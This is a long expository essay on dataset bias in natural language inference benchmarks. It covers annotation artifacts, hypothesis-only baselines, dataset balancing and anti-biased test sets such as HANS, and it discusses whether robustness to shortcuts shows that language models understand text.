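# Robustness to dataset bias as evidence that language models understand text

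## Language understanding benchmarks and the argument from robustness

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. They designed several well-known benchmarks to measure language understanding, meaning whether a model works out what a sentence means and what follows from it.

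Benchmark scores can mislead because the people who write the questions leave accidental patterns in them. In one kind of test, for example, "not" appears mostly in questions whose answer is "contradiction", so a model can pick that answer without working out what the sentences mean. A dataset bias is a pattern like this, which predicts the answer but isn't part of the reasoning being tested. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a pattern and fails where the pattern breaks down. A model is robust to dataset bias if its accuracy holds up on questions where the pattern points to the wrong answer. Many researchers argue that this robustness, rather than the ordinary benchmark score, shows whether a model understands text.

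### Natural language inference and its benchmarks

Much of the debate concerns a single task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The usual name for the third label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

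| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the first hypothesis follows. The dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick, so the second is neutral. The third contradicts the premise only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Such assumptions cause trouble. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if there was one boat, but is neutral if there were two. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by tying each pair of sentences to a single photograph.

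They chose the task because they took entailment and contradiction to be central to all linguistic meaning. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave a more practical reason. A translation system has to both understand a sentence and produce one, so its score reflects both abilities. An NLI system only picks one of three labels, so the only difficult part is representing what the sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tenses, pronouns and ambiguities. That reasoning holds only if the system has no easier way to pick the right label.

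The 2015 collection is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. About 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay, read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one new sentence for each label. Bowman and colleagues divided the resulting 570,152 pairs into the three sets that are standard in machine learning. A model learns from the training set (550,152 pairs). Developers use the validation set (10,000) to compare versions and choose settings, and they keep the test set (10,000) for the final measurement. Standard accuracy is accuracy on validation or test examples produced by the same process as the training examples. No caption occurs in more than one set, so a model cannot answer correctly by recalling a pair from training, but all three sets come from the same pool of workers following the same instructions.

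Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, because SNLI's captions describe only concrete scenes and the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. The training examples come from five of these genres. The test examples are split into a "matched" portion from the same five and a "mismatched" portion from the other five. ESIM, a neural network near the top of the SNLI rankings with 86.7%, reached 72.3% on the matched portion and 72.1% on the mismatched one. The mismatched portion tests robustness to changes in subject and style. However, the workers wrote its hypotheses in the same way, so it does not test whether a model relies on shortcuts that come from how the hypotheses were written.

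Two collections of tasks then brought such scores wide attention. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine English tasks, including MNLI, sentiment in film reviews and the recognition of duplicate questions, and ranked systems by their average score. They wanted models whose understanding went beyond superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced *SuperGLUE*, a "hard-to-game" successor with eight harder tasks. Two years later Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, considered all eight effectively saturated, but noted that the top systems could still fail badly on simple test cases. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021),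 the field by then treated GLUE as a general marker of its progress, so success on a handful of tasks was taken as progress on language understanding as a whole.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

The systems that overtook the human estimates followed a three-step recipe that Linzen (2020) describes in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* Developers first pretrain a network on a vast body of text, typically by having it fill in missing words. BERT, released in 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words this way, and T5, released a year later, learned from about 130 billion. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on the benchmark's own training set, which for MNLI contains 392,702 labelled pairs. This adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right label becomes more probable. Finally, they measure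 accuracy on a test set from the same source.

People mostly use current large language models by prompting them rather than fine-tuning them. The weights stay fixed, and the user supplies a prompt containing an instruction and the two sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ended their instruction by asking for a one-word answer from the three labels. For the models they ran themselves, they took the most probable label as the answer. A prompt may also include a few solved examples. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. With no examples, the models did poorly on four of five NLI benchmarks. A single example helped greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Newer models can do without examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report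 88.9% on MNLI for Qwen3.8-27B from the instruction alone, against 87.8% for RoBERTa, an older model, after fine-tuning.

At that level the remaining errors are not very informative. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items where the largest Llama model's answer differed from the dataset's label, and in every one they found some room for interpretation about the right label.

Fine-tuning gives a model more opportunity to learn shortcuts than prompting does, because it exposes the model to hundreds of thousands of examples that share one benchmark's quirks. A person who takes the same test has had no such exposure, so Linzen proposed that researchers stop fine-tuning on the benchmarks they use for evaluation. Prompting comes closer to that ideal, unless the benchmark was in the model's pretraining text, which would contaminate the result.

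### Why a shortcut passes the standard test

Linzen explains why "not" in the hypothesis predicts contradiction in the finished collection. A worker who has to contradict "The man is sleeping" will often write "The man is not sleeping", while a worker who needs a sentence that follows from the premise will seldom use "not". This correlation is not a valid rule of inference, since "The man is awake" entails "The man is not sleeping". But a random split of the collection puts the same writing habits in the training and test sets, so a correlation that helps in training helps about as much in the test.

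A little arithmetic shows how tight the limit is. Take the intended rule and a shortcut, and let *d* be the share of examples on which they give different answers. On all other examples the two are right or wrong together, so

|accuracy of intended rule − accuracy of shortcut| ≤ *d*.

If *d* is 5% in the collection, the scores of a system that reasons and one that does not will differ by no more than about five percentage points on a random test set. Adding more random examples measures this gap more precisely but does not widen it. Widening it requires looking for examples on which the rules disagree. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, call examples that the bias helps to solve "biased" and the counterexamples "anti-biased", and they assume that biased examples make up most of both the training and test portions of an ordinary dataset.

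Training also does little to favour the intended rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) observe in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that if a shortcut gives the right output most of the time, the training loss is already low, and further training changes the model little.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by at least three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement could not show which feature it had learned to use. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell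 to random guessing, which showed that it had relied on position. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, even though people see it as the obvious solution.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis likewise conclude that a benchmark cannot show whether a current language model is using cues or inference when both methods would produce similar scores.

### The argument in numbered premises

This worry predates these benchmarks. In the Stanford course slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts recalls that Hector Levesque asked in 2013 whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person can work out that the answer is "no" because a crocodile's legs are too short to clear the high hedges. A program might reach the same answer through a shortcut, and Levesque saw no easy way to write questions that rule out such shortcuts.

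Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, turned the worry into a proposal. Standard accuracy, they argued, leaves it unclear how far a system understands language, because superficial cues are right most of the time. Researchers should therefore alter the test so that systems relying on such cues fail and systems with real understanding get the credit. In full, the argument needs four premises. (The numbers keep them apart from the premise sentences of NLI.)

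(1) A model can reach high standard accuracy by shortcuts.

(2) On some test sets those shortcuts fail.

(3) A model that succeeds on such a test set uses the intended reasoning.

(4) To use that reasoning is to understand.

Many discussions add a converse claim, which needs its own defence:

(5) A model that fails on such a test set does not understand.

Premise (1) is a claim about what is possible, not about any particular model. It also applies to benchmarks newer than GLUE. *ABCD* (2026) reports that large language models can still exploit shortcuts in current multiple-choice benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

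Premise (2) requires more than a hard test. The intended reasoning must still lead to the right answer, because otherwise failure would not show that a model relied on a shortcut. Jia and Liang therefore require that a human reader would judge the answer to an altered question correct. The premise also covers only the shortcuts someone has thought of, so a test set that defeats the "not" rule may leave a dozen others that still work.

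The argument therefore depends mostly on premise (3), which is an inference by elimination: the shortcut would have failed and the model did not, so the model must have reasoned. This inference is safe only if the list of alternatives is complete. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the unstated assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like method. They give the example of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls but were actually smelling the paint. An experimenter who controlled for the brightness of the colours but not for the odour of the paint would still have concluded that the rats had good colour vision.

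Premise (4) is about the meaning of the word "understand", so no test result can settle it. A reader may grant that a model draws the right inferences for the right reasons and still deny that it understands.

(5) does not follow from the other four. They concern the inference from success to understanding, while (5) concerns the inference from failure to a lack of understanding. A sceptic may accept only (5), thinking that failure exposes a shortcut and that success means only that the shortcut is better hidden. Someone else may take success as evidence of understanding but excuse failure on the ground that the model's training data gave it no chance to learn what the new test demands. Potts raises this possibility with a puzzle: what comes after 3, 3, 5, 4? The answer is 4, if the numbers are the letter counts of "one", "two", "three", "four", "five". Missing this does not show that a person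 lacks an understanding of numbers, because the four numbers in the puzzle fit too many rules.

### How much a pass is worth

A test result shifts opinion by degrees, although the premises read as all or nothing. The likelihood ratio measures this shift. It is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The odds one should give the first explanation after the test are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

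Suppose a model scores highly either because it understands the text or because it uses a shortcut. A "pass" is any score above an agreed mark. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes the two explanations were equally likely before the test.

| Test and rival explanation | Passes if it understands | Passes if it uses the shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding after a pass |
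|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Anti-biased test, shortcut it was built against | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| Anti-biased test, unforeseen shortcut | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 53% |

Passing the standard test is almost no evidence of understanding, even though a system that understands is more likely to pass it than to pass the anti-biased test. The strength of the evidence depends only on how much more likely a pass is if the model understands than if it uses a shortcut. The last two rows describe the same test and result, but the evidence is strong in one and weak in the other because they differ in which shortcut the model might be using.

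In practice nobody knows which kind of shortcut a model relies on. Suppose a model that relies on a shortcut has a one in ten chance of relying on an unforeseen one. It then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.115, and the ratio drops from 16 to about 7. Making the test harder for models that use the known shortcut could raise the ratio to at most 0.80 / 0.07, or about 11, even if those models never passed. Raising it further would require a test that models using the unforeseen shortcut also fail, and somebody would have to suspect that shortcut before designing such a test.

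With the same numbers, a system that understands fails the anti-biased test with probability 0.20, and one that uses the known shortcut fails it with probability 0.95. A failure therefore favours the shortcut by a factor of 4.75, and someone who began at even odds should still give understanding a probability of about 17%. On these assumptions, (5) is likely to be right in a given case but is not reliable enough to be a general rule. The calculation also leaves out models that reason on some examples and fall back on a shortcut for the rest.

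## Dataset bias: how a test can be passed without the intended reasoning

Premise (1) of the argument is that a model can reach high accuracy on a standard test by using shortcuts. NLI allows a direct check because the label depends on how two sentences relate. A model given only one of them, the hypothesis, should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Three papers from 2018 reported that a hypothesis-only model labels about two-thirds of SNLI examples correctly.

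### How writing habits become cues

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for habits in how SNLI's workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. In one premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, that there are at least three people on the dock, leaves out who they are. The neutral one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction, that she is not taking money for any of her sticks, adds a "not". All three labels are correct, but workers who need many such sentences quickly will reuse the same few methods, and each method produces typical words.

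To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment. Words that add details, such as "tall", "sad" and "because", are associated with neutral hypotheses. "Nobody" and "no" are associated with contradiction, as are "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers often made them by deleting words from the premise.

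The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their example about two dogs in a field, the dogs become "animals", the field becomes "outdoors", and the neutral sentence adds "to catch a stick". These habits, among others, turned up in the finished collection.

A shortcut has to combine many cues to get a high score, because any single word helps with only a small share of the examples. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 contradictions containing "nobody" in SNLI's training set, and only 13 examples with other labels that contain the word. Labeling every example with "nobody" a contradiction would therefore be right more than 99% of the time, but it would identify only about 1.3% of the contradictions.

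### What a model can score without the premise

A partial-input baseline measures how accurately a model can predict labels from the combined cues in only part of the input. Researchers delete the same part of every example in the training and test sets, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. They usually compare the result with the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common label.

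Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers. For each label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability of each word in the hypothesis given that label, then picks the label with the largest product. It ignores word order. Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the hypothesis in order.

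| Source | Test set | Hypothesis only | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Tsuchiya | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

The two MNLI scores are nearly equal, although the mismatched portion comes from genres the classifier never saw in training. Evidently, the cues come from how workers write hypotheses, and they carry over from one genre to another.

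Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose the cues determine the answer for a share *k* of the examples and the classifier guesses randomly among the three labels for the rest. Then 0.67 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, so *k* is about one half. On this rough estimate, the cues are enough to answer about half of SNLI without the premise.

SICK, an older and smaller NLI collection, helps to identify the cause. Like SNLI, it draws on photo captions and has a similar vocabulary, but its sentences were derived from the captions using hand-written rules, so nobody wrote a sentence to fit a label. The hypotheses alone did not help Tsuchiya's classifier predict SICK's labels.

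Cues can also come from sources other than crowdworkers. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets, including some whose hypotheses no crowdworker had written. In one of these, FN+, a program replaced a word in each sentence with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences, so bad grammar suggested "not entailed". Another, SPR, asks whether the things mentioned in a sentence have certain properties. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from the grammar cue, since such knowledge is arguably part of understanding language,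 even if it is not what an NLI test is meant to measure.

Later work found the same weakness in newer data and with stronger models. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported that RoBERTa, given only the hypotheses, scored 71.6% on SNLI. They also trained a multilingual model on MNLI's English hypotheses and tested it on human translations into 14 other languages. It scored 55.0%, while always choosing the majority label would score 33.3%. Because the translations no longer contained the English cue words, the model must have learned something about what workers chose to say as well as how they worded it.

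Replacing the workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also beat the majority baseline on three NLI datasets whose hypotheses came from language models. A classifier trained on one of these datasets did much better on the other two than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar patterns. In these datasets the capitalised word "There" was a clue to entailment, perhaps because the models had copied the style of the examples in their prompts. Researchers still use hypothesis-only classifiers. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one on top of ELECTRA, a pretrained network.

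### Whether models that see both sentences use the cues

A hypothesis-only score of 70% does not fully establish premise (1). In 2018 the best models that read both sentences scored about 89% on SNLI, and later ones passed 90%. Cues in the hypothesis can't explain all of that accuracy, but they may explain much of it.

To estimate how much models rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. They then tested three models that read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because hard examples may be difficult for other reasons, and a mislabelled example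 is likely to land in the hard part regardless of the method a model uses.

In a second, more direct experiment, Tsuchiya took two neural networks trained on complete SNLI examples and replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. A network that relied on comparing the two sentences should have dropped to chance. On the examples that naive Bayes had got right, one network scored 66.0% and the other 56.7%, compared with about 37% for always giving the most common label. On the remaining examples, both scored about 34%. At least on the first group, the networks could often predict the correct label from the hypothesis alone.

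Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, also trained models on complete examples and removed the premises at test time. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 91.9% to 45.3%, while a simple word-counting classifier's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.8%. This suggests that RoBERTa, the stronger model, depends much more on the premise, though some of the fall may be because it saw no examples without premises in training.

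In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that researchers had confused what a model could do with what it does. They imagine teaching a person a task from examples that contain cues that give away the answer. The person has to rely on those cues if the teacher hides the premises, but may learn to do the task properly if shown the full examples.

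They tested this by choosing examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had got right, keeping each hypothesis, and changing the premise so that a different label became correct. Any cue in the hypothesis therefore still points to the old label. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new premise puts her in the Sahara, which makes it an entailment. On 300 such SNLI examples, RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% when a neutral example became an entailment.

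RoBERTa averaged 73% over the six, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. A model that followed hypothesis cues alone would do far worse than 73%, so RoBERTa clearly used the premises. But Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of its errors to strong cues that overrode the premise, so the title of their paper is too sweeping. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that answer from a prompt. It found that how much models rely on part of the input varies with the task and the data.

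Premise (1) thus holds in a limited form. Hypothesis cues are enough for roughly 70% accuracy on SNLI, and some earlier models got much of their accuracy from them. RoBERTa's other 20 points come from using the premise sentence in some way, which may be inference or a shortcut involving both sentences.

### Which correlations count as bias

Few people would argue that "cat" is a legitimate sign of contradiction, but negation is less clear, since it is a natural way to contradict somebody. Potts, in *Natural Language Inference*, another set of Stanford slides, calls negation our best way of establishing relevant contradictions. He still classes it as an artifact, because one could build a dataset in which negation goes with the other labels without confusing human readers. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that the link between negation and contradiction appears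 in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. Huang and Zhu also found that "not" was the strongest cue in a dataset on understanding arguments.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which p(*y* | *x*ᵢ), the probability of label *y* given that the text contains word *x*ᵢ, is the same for every label. In a sentiment task, for example, a review that contains "amazing" should be equally likely to be labelled "positive" or "negative".

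Real film reviews are not like that, as they acknowledge. Most reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable, and a program for sorting reviews should use this pattern. But the pattern only reflects how often people choose the word in favourable reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic and looks at the rest of the sentence, so a test of that competence should not give marks for spotting the word.

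Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show why human writers will not produce such data. A writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, but when an example pairs a certain word with an unexpected label, the writer discards it with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples with that word, the expected and unexpected labels occur in the ratio 1 to 1 − *r*, so the expected label makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of them. If *r* is one third, its share is 60%. Collecting more data from the same writers does not remove the imbalance, because the observed share converges to 60%.

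Their test for such a bias uses the statistic

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for SNLI's three. The denominator is the standard deviation of p that chance alone would produce. For a word that occurs in 400 two-label examples, 60% of them with one label,

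z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.50 × 0.50/400) = 0.10 / 0.025 = 4.

An unbiased word would reach 4 or more about three times in 100,000. A value of 4 would therefore be convincing for a single word, but SNLI has a vocabulary of 28,000, so about one unbiased word should reach 4 by chance. To correct for this, Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level, 0.01, by 28,000, which raises the cut-off to about 4.96. The word in the example falls below this cut-off and, with the same 60% share, would need to occur in about 615 examples to reach it.

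With the share fixed at 60%, z would be 1.3 with 40 examples and 12.6 with 4,000. The statistic therefore measures how certain we can be that a bias exists, and a frequent word can have a large z even if its bias is weak. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment is "there". Earlier searches, which ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label, missed many of these common words.

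Weak cues still affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. Gardner and colleagues admit that one-word inputs are unnatural, but Serrano and colleagues found a similar effect on ordinary SNLI test examples. Their RoBERTa models were more accurate when a cue word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with another (p ≤ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷).

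Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose a dataset contains the sentence "the pizza was amazing" and its reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who normally use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In Eisenstein's terms, the label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza", meaning that changing this word never changes the label. If a word predicts the label despite this invariance, the correlation is spurious in the ordinary sense and is likely to disappear in data from elsewhere.

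The z statistic can't separate the two cases. In Eisenstein's simplified world, half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a share (1 + α)/2 of the pizza reviews is positive. If α is 0.2, that share is 60%, so 400 pizza reviews give "pizza" a z of 4. If 400 reviews contain "amazing" and 60% of them are positive, z is again 4. Telling the two words apart requires knowledge of food and English. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that no definition of "spurious" works without such knowledge of the subject.

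He also shows that a dataset would have to be strange to meet the strict definition. A reviewer can express approval with "was delicious" or with "wasn't disappointing". The verb and the adjective would each be uncorrelated with sentiment only if half of all positive reviews took the second form and half of all negative ones said something like "wasn't delicious". Nobody would call a collection of reviews biased for lacking this pattern. Even in a collection that had it, changing either word would reverse the sentiment, so a word can affect the answer without being correlated with it.

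*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a related distinction between words that are irrelevant to the label and words that a reader needs but that are not enough to determine the label on their own. A model should ignore the irrelevant words, but it has to use the others together with the rest of the sentence.

Eisenstein and Gardner and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because they have different purposes. Eisenstein wants to know which correlations will mislead a model when the data changes. Gardner and colleagues want to know which ones let a model score well without combining words into a meaning. A test of understanding has to deal with both kinds of correlation. A model that answers "positive" whenever it meets "amazing" is using a shortcut, even though the word really is evidence of a good review, because the model ignores the context that a reader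 would check. But Eisenstein is right that a high z is only a reason to examine a word more closely, and doesn't show that a good reader would ignore it.

### Why bias cannot simply be removed

Deleting examples is the simplest way to try to stop cues from predicting the label, but it can create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed examples and becomes a cue for "not a contradiction". Deleting easy examples also removes good ones. "Animal" is a cue for entailment partly because dogs are animals, which a model should learn.

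Editing examples can work better, provided the edits change the label about half the time. Suppose 60% of the examples with some word are positive. If editors keep the word and reverse every label, 40% will be positive, and the word will be as informative as before. If they reverse half of the labels at random, the share becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. Gardner and colleagues compared two sets of edited examples. In BoolQ's yes/no questions, the edits changed the label a little under half the time for a typical word, and almost all the detectable cues disappeared. In IMDb's film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts had about as many cues as the originals. The exact result assumes that edits affect each word independently, which human editors can't ensure, so Gardner and colleagues offer it as a guideline.

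Serrano and colleagues kept all the examples but changed how much each one counted in training. They searched for weights that would make every word occurring at least 100 times equally common under each label. The word "nobody", for example, appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Each of those 13 would have to count, on average, about 360 times as much as each contradiction, and 13 sentences offer little variety to learn from. The search reduced the bias of single words in three of four datasets, all but MNLI. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained. Correlations between labels and pairs of adjacent words were also stronger in the reweighted data than before.

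Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-line example of how this can happen:

| Training text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so this is a competency problem by the strict definition. A model can label all four pairs correctly by learning what the words mean, but memorising the pairs works just as well. A model that memorises them fails on "not very good", which contains "very good", and has no basis for labelling "good" alone. Removing this shortcut requires balancing pairs across labels, and longer phrases such as "worst day ever" then need balancing for the same reason.

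Balancing larger and larger combinations of words eventually leaves nothing to learn from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but the pair determines it. If the pairs are balanced too, by adding cases where each pair has the opposite answer, XOR can't be learned from the data. Likewise, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common under each label, the texts contain no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the shortcuts but keeps enough information to learn from.

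Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing a training set against every spurious correlation would be desirable. Texts leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults: people are happy to receive gifts, and elephants are taller than zebras. Each default has exceptions, such as an unwanted gift, so by a strict standard each is a spurious correlation. A training set balanced against all of them would contain as many disappointing gifts as welcome ones, and a model could not learn from it how people usually feel about gifts. Schwartz and Stanovsky consider such defaults central to understanding language, even though they sometimes mislead. They would rather train models on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, let them decline to answer when a text is unclear, and stop fine-tuning on large training sets where a few examples are enough.

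They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. Their objection about common sense applies mainly to training data, because a model does not learn from a test set and so loses no knowledge when one is balanced. Subtler cues can still remain in a balanced test set, and this problem has appeared in newer datasets. Saxon and colleagues examined a version of SNLI that other researchers had generated to remove its biases. A hypothesis-only model still scored 65.3% on it, compared with 35.5% for always choosing the majority label.

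### What a failed baseline leaves open

A dataset can be biased even when a partial-input baseline does no better than chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. In the first, they made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that is also given the premise can read the answer from it.

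A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they hid the label more carefully in a second dataset. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
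| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither partial-input baseline can use the code word it sees to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by memorising the label for each of the nine code-word combinations, without understanding any English.

Real data contains milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the extra word let the model solve 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", though the noun alone would give a reader little reason to do so. In the training data, children mentioned near the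 word "camera" tend to be smiling at it.

Tsuchiya's hypothesis-only classifier detected no bias in SICK, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and the number of words shared by the two sentences predicted its labels well. A rule based on shared words compares the premise with the hypothesis, so a baseline that reads only one of them cannot detect it. A model can also gain accuracy on MNLI by using such a rule.

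## Anti-biased test sets: examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Premise (2) of the argument is that the shortcuts fail on some test sets. Researchers build such a set from examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer but a careful reader gives the right one. Ordinary test sets contain few of these, so someone has to write them, generate them or pick them out of existing data.

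### HANS and the word-overlap rule

McCoy and colleagues generated a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for three rules that compare the words of the two sentences. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only words from the premise. The subsequence rule also requires those words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent rule further requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. The second and third rules are therefore each a special case of the one before.

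| Rule | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

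McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because the rules usually give the right label in MNLI's training set. The set contains 2,158 entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, and only 261 such pairs with another label, so the overlap rule is right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. The two narrower rules are each right on about 95%. The subsequence rule has 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58.

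Even the 261 counterexamples may not teach a model much. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule everywhere else.

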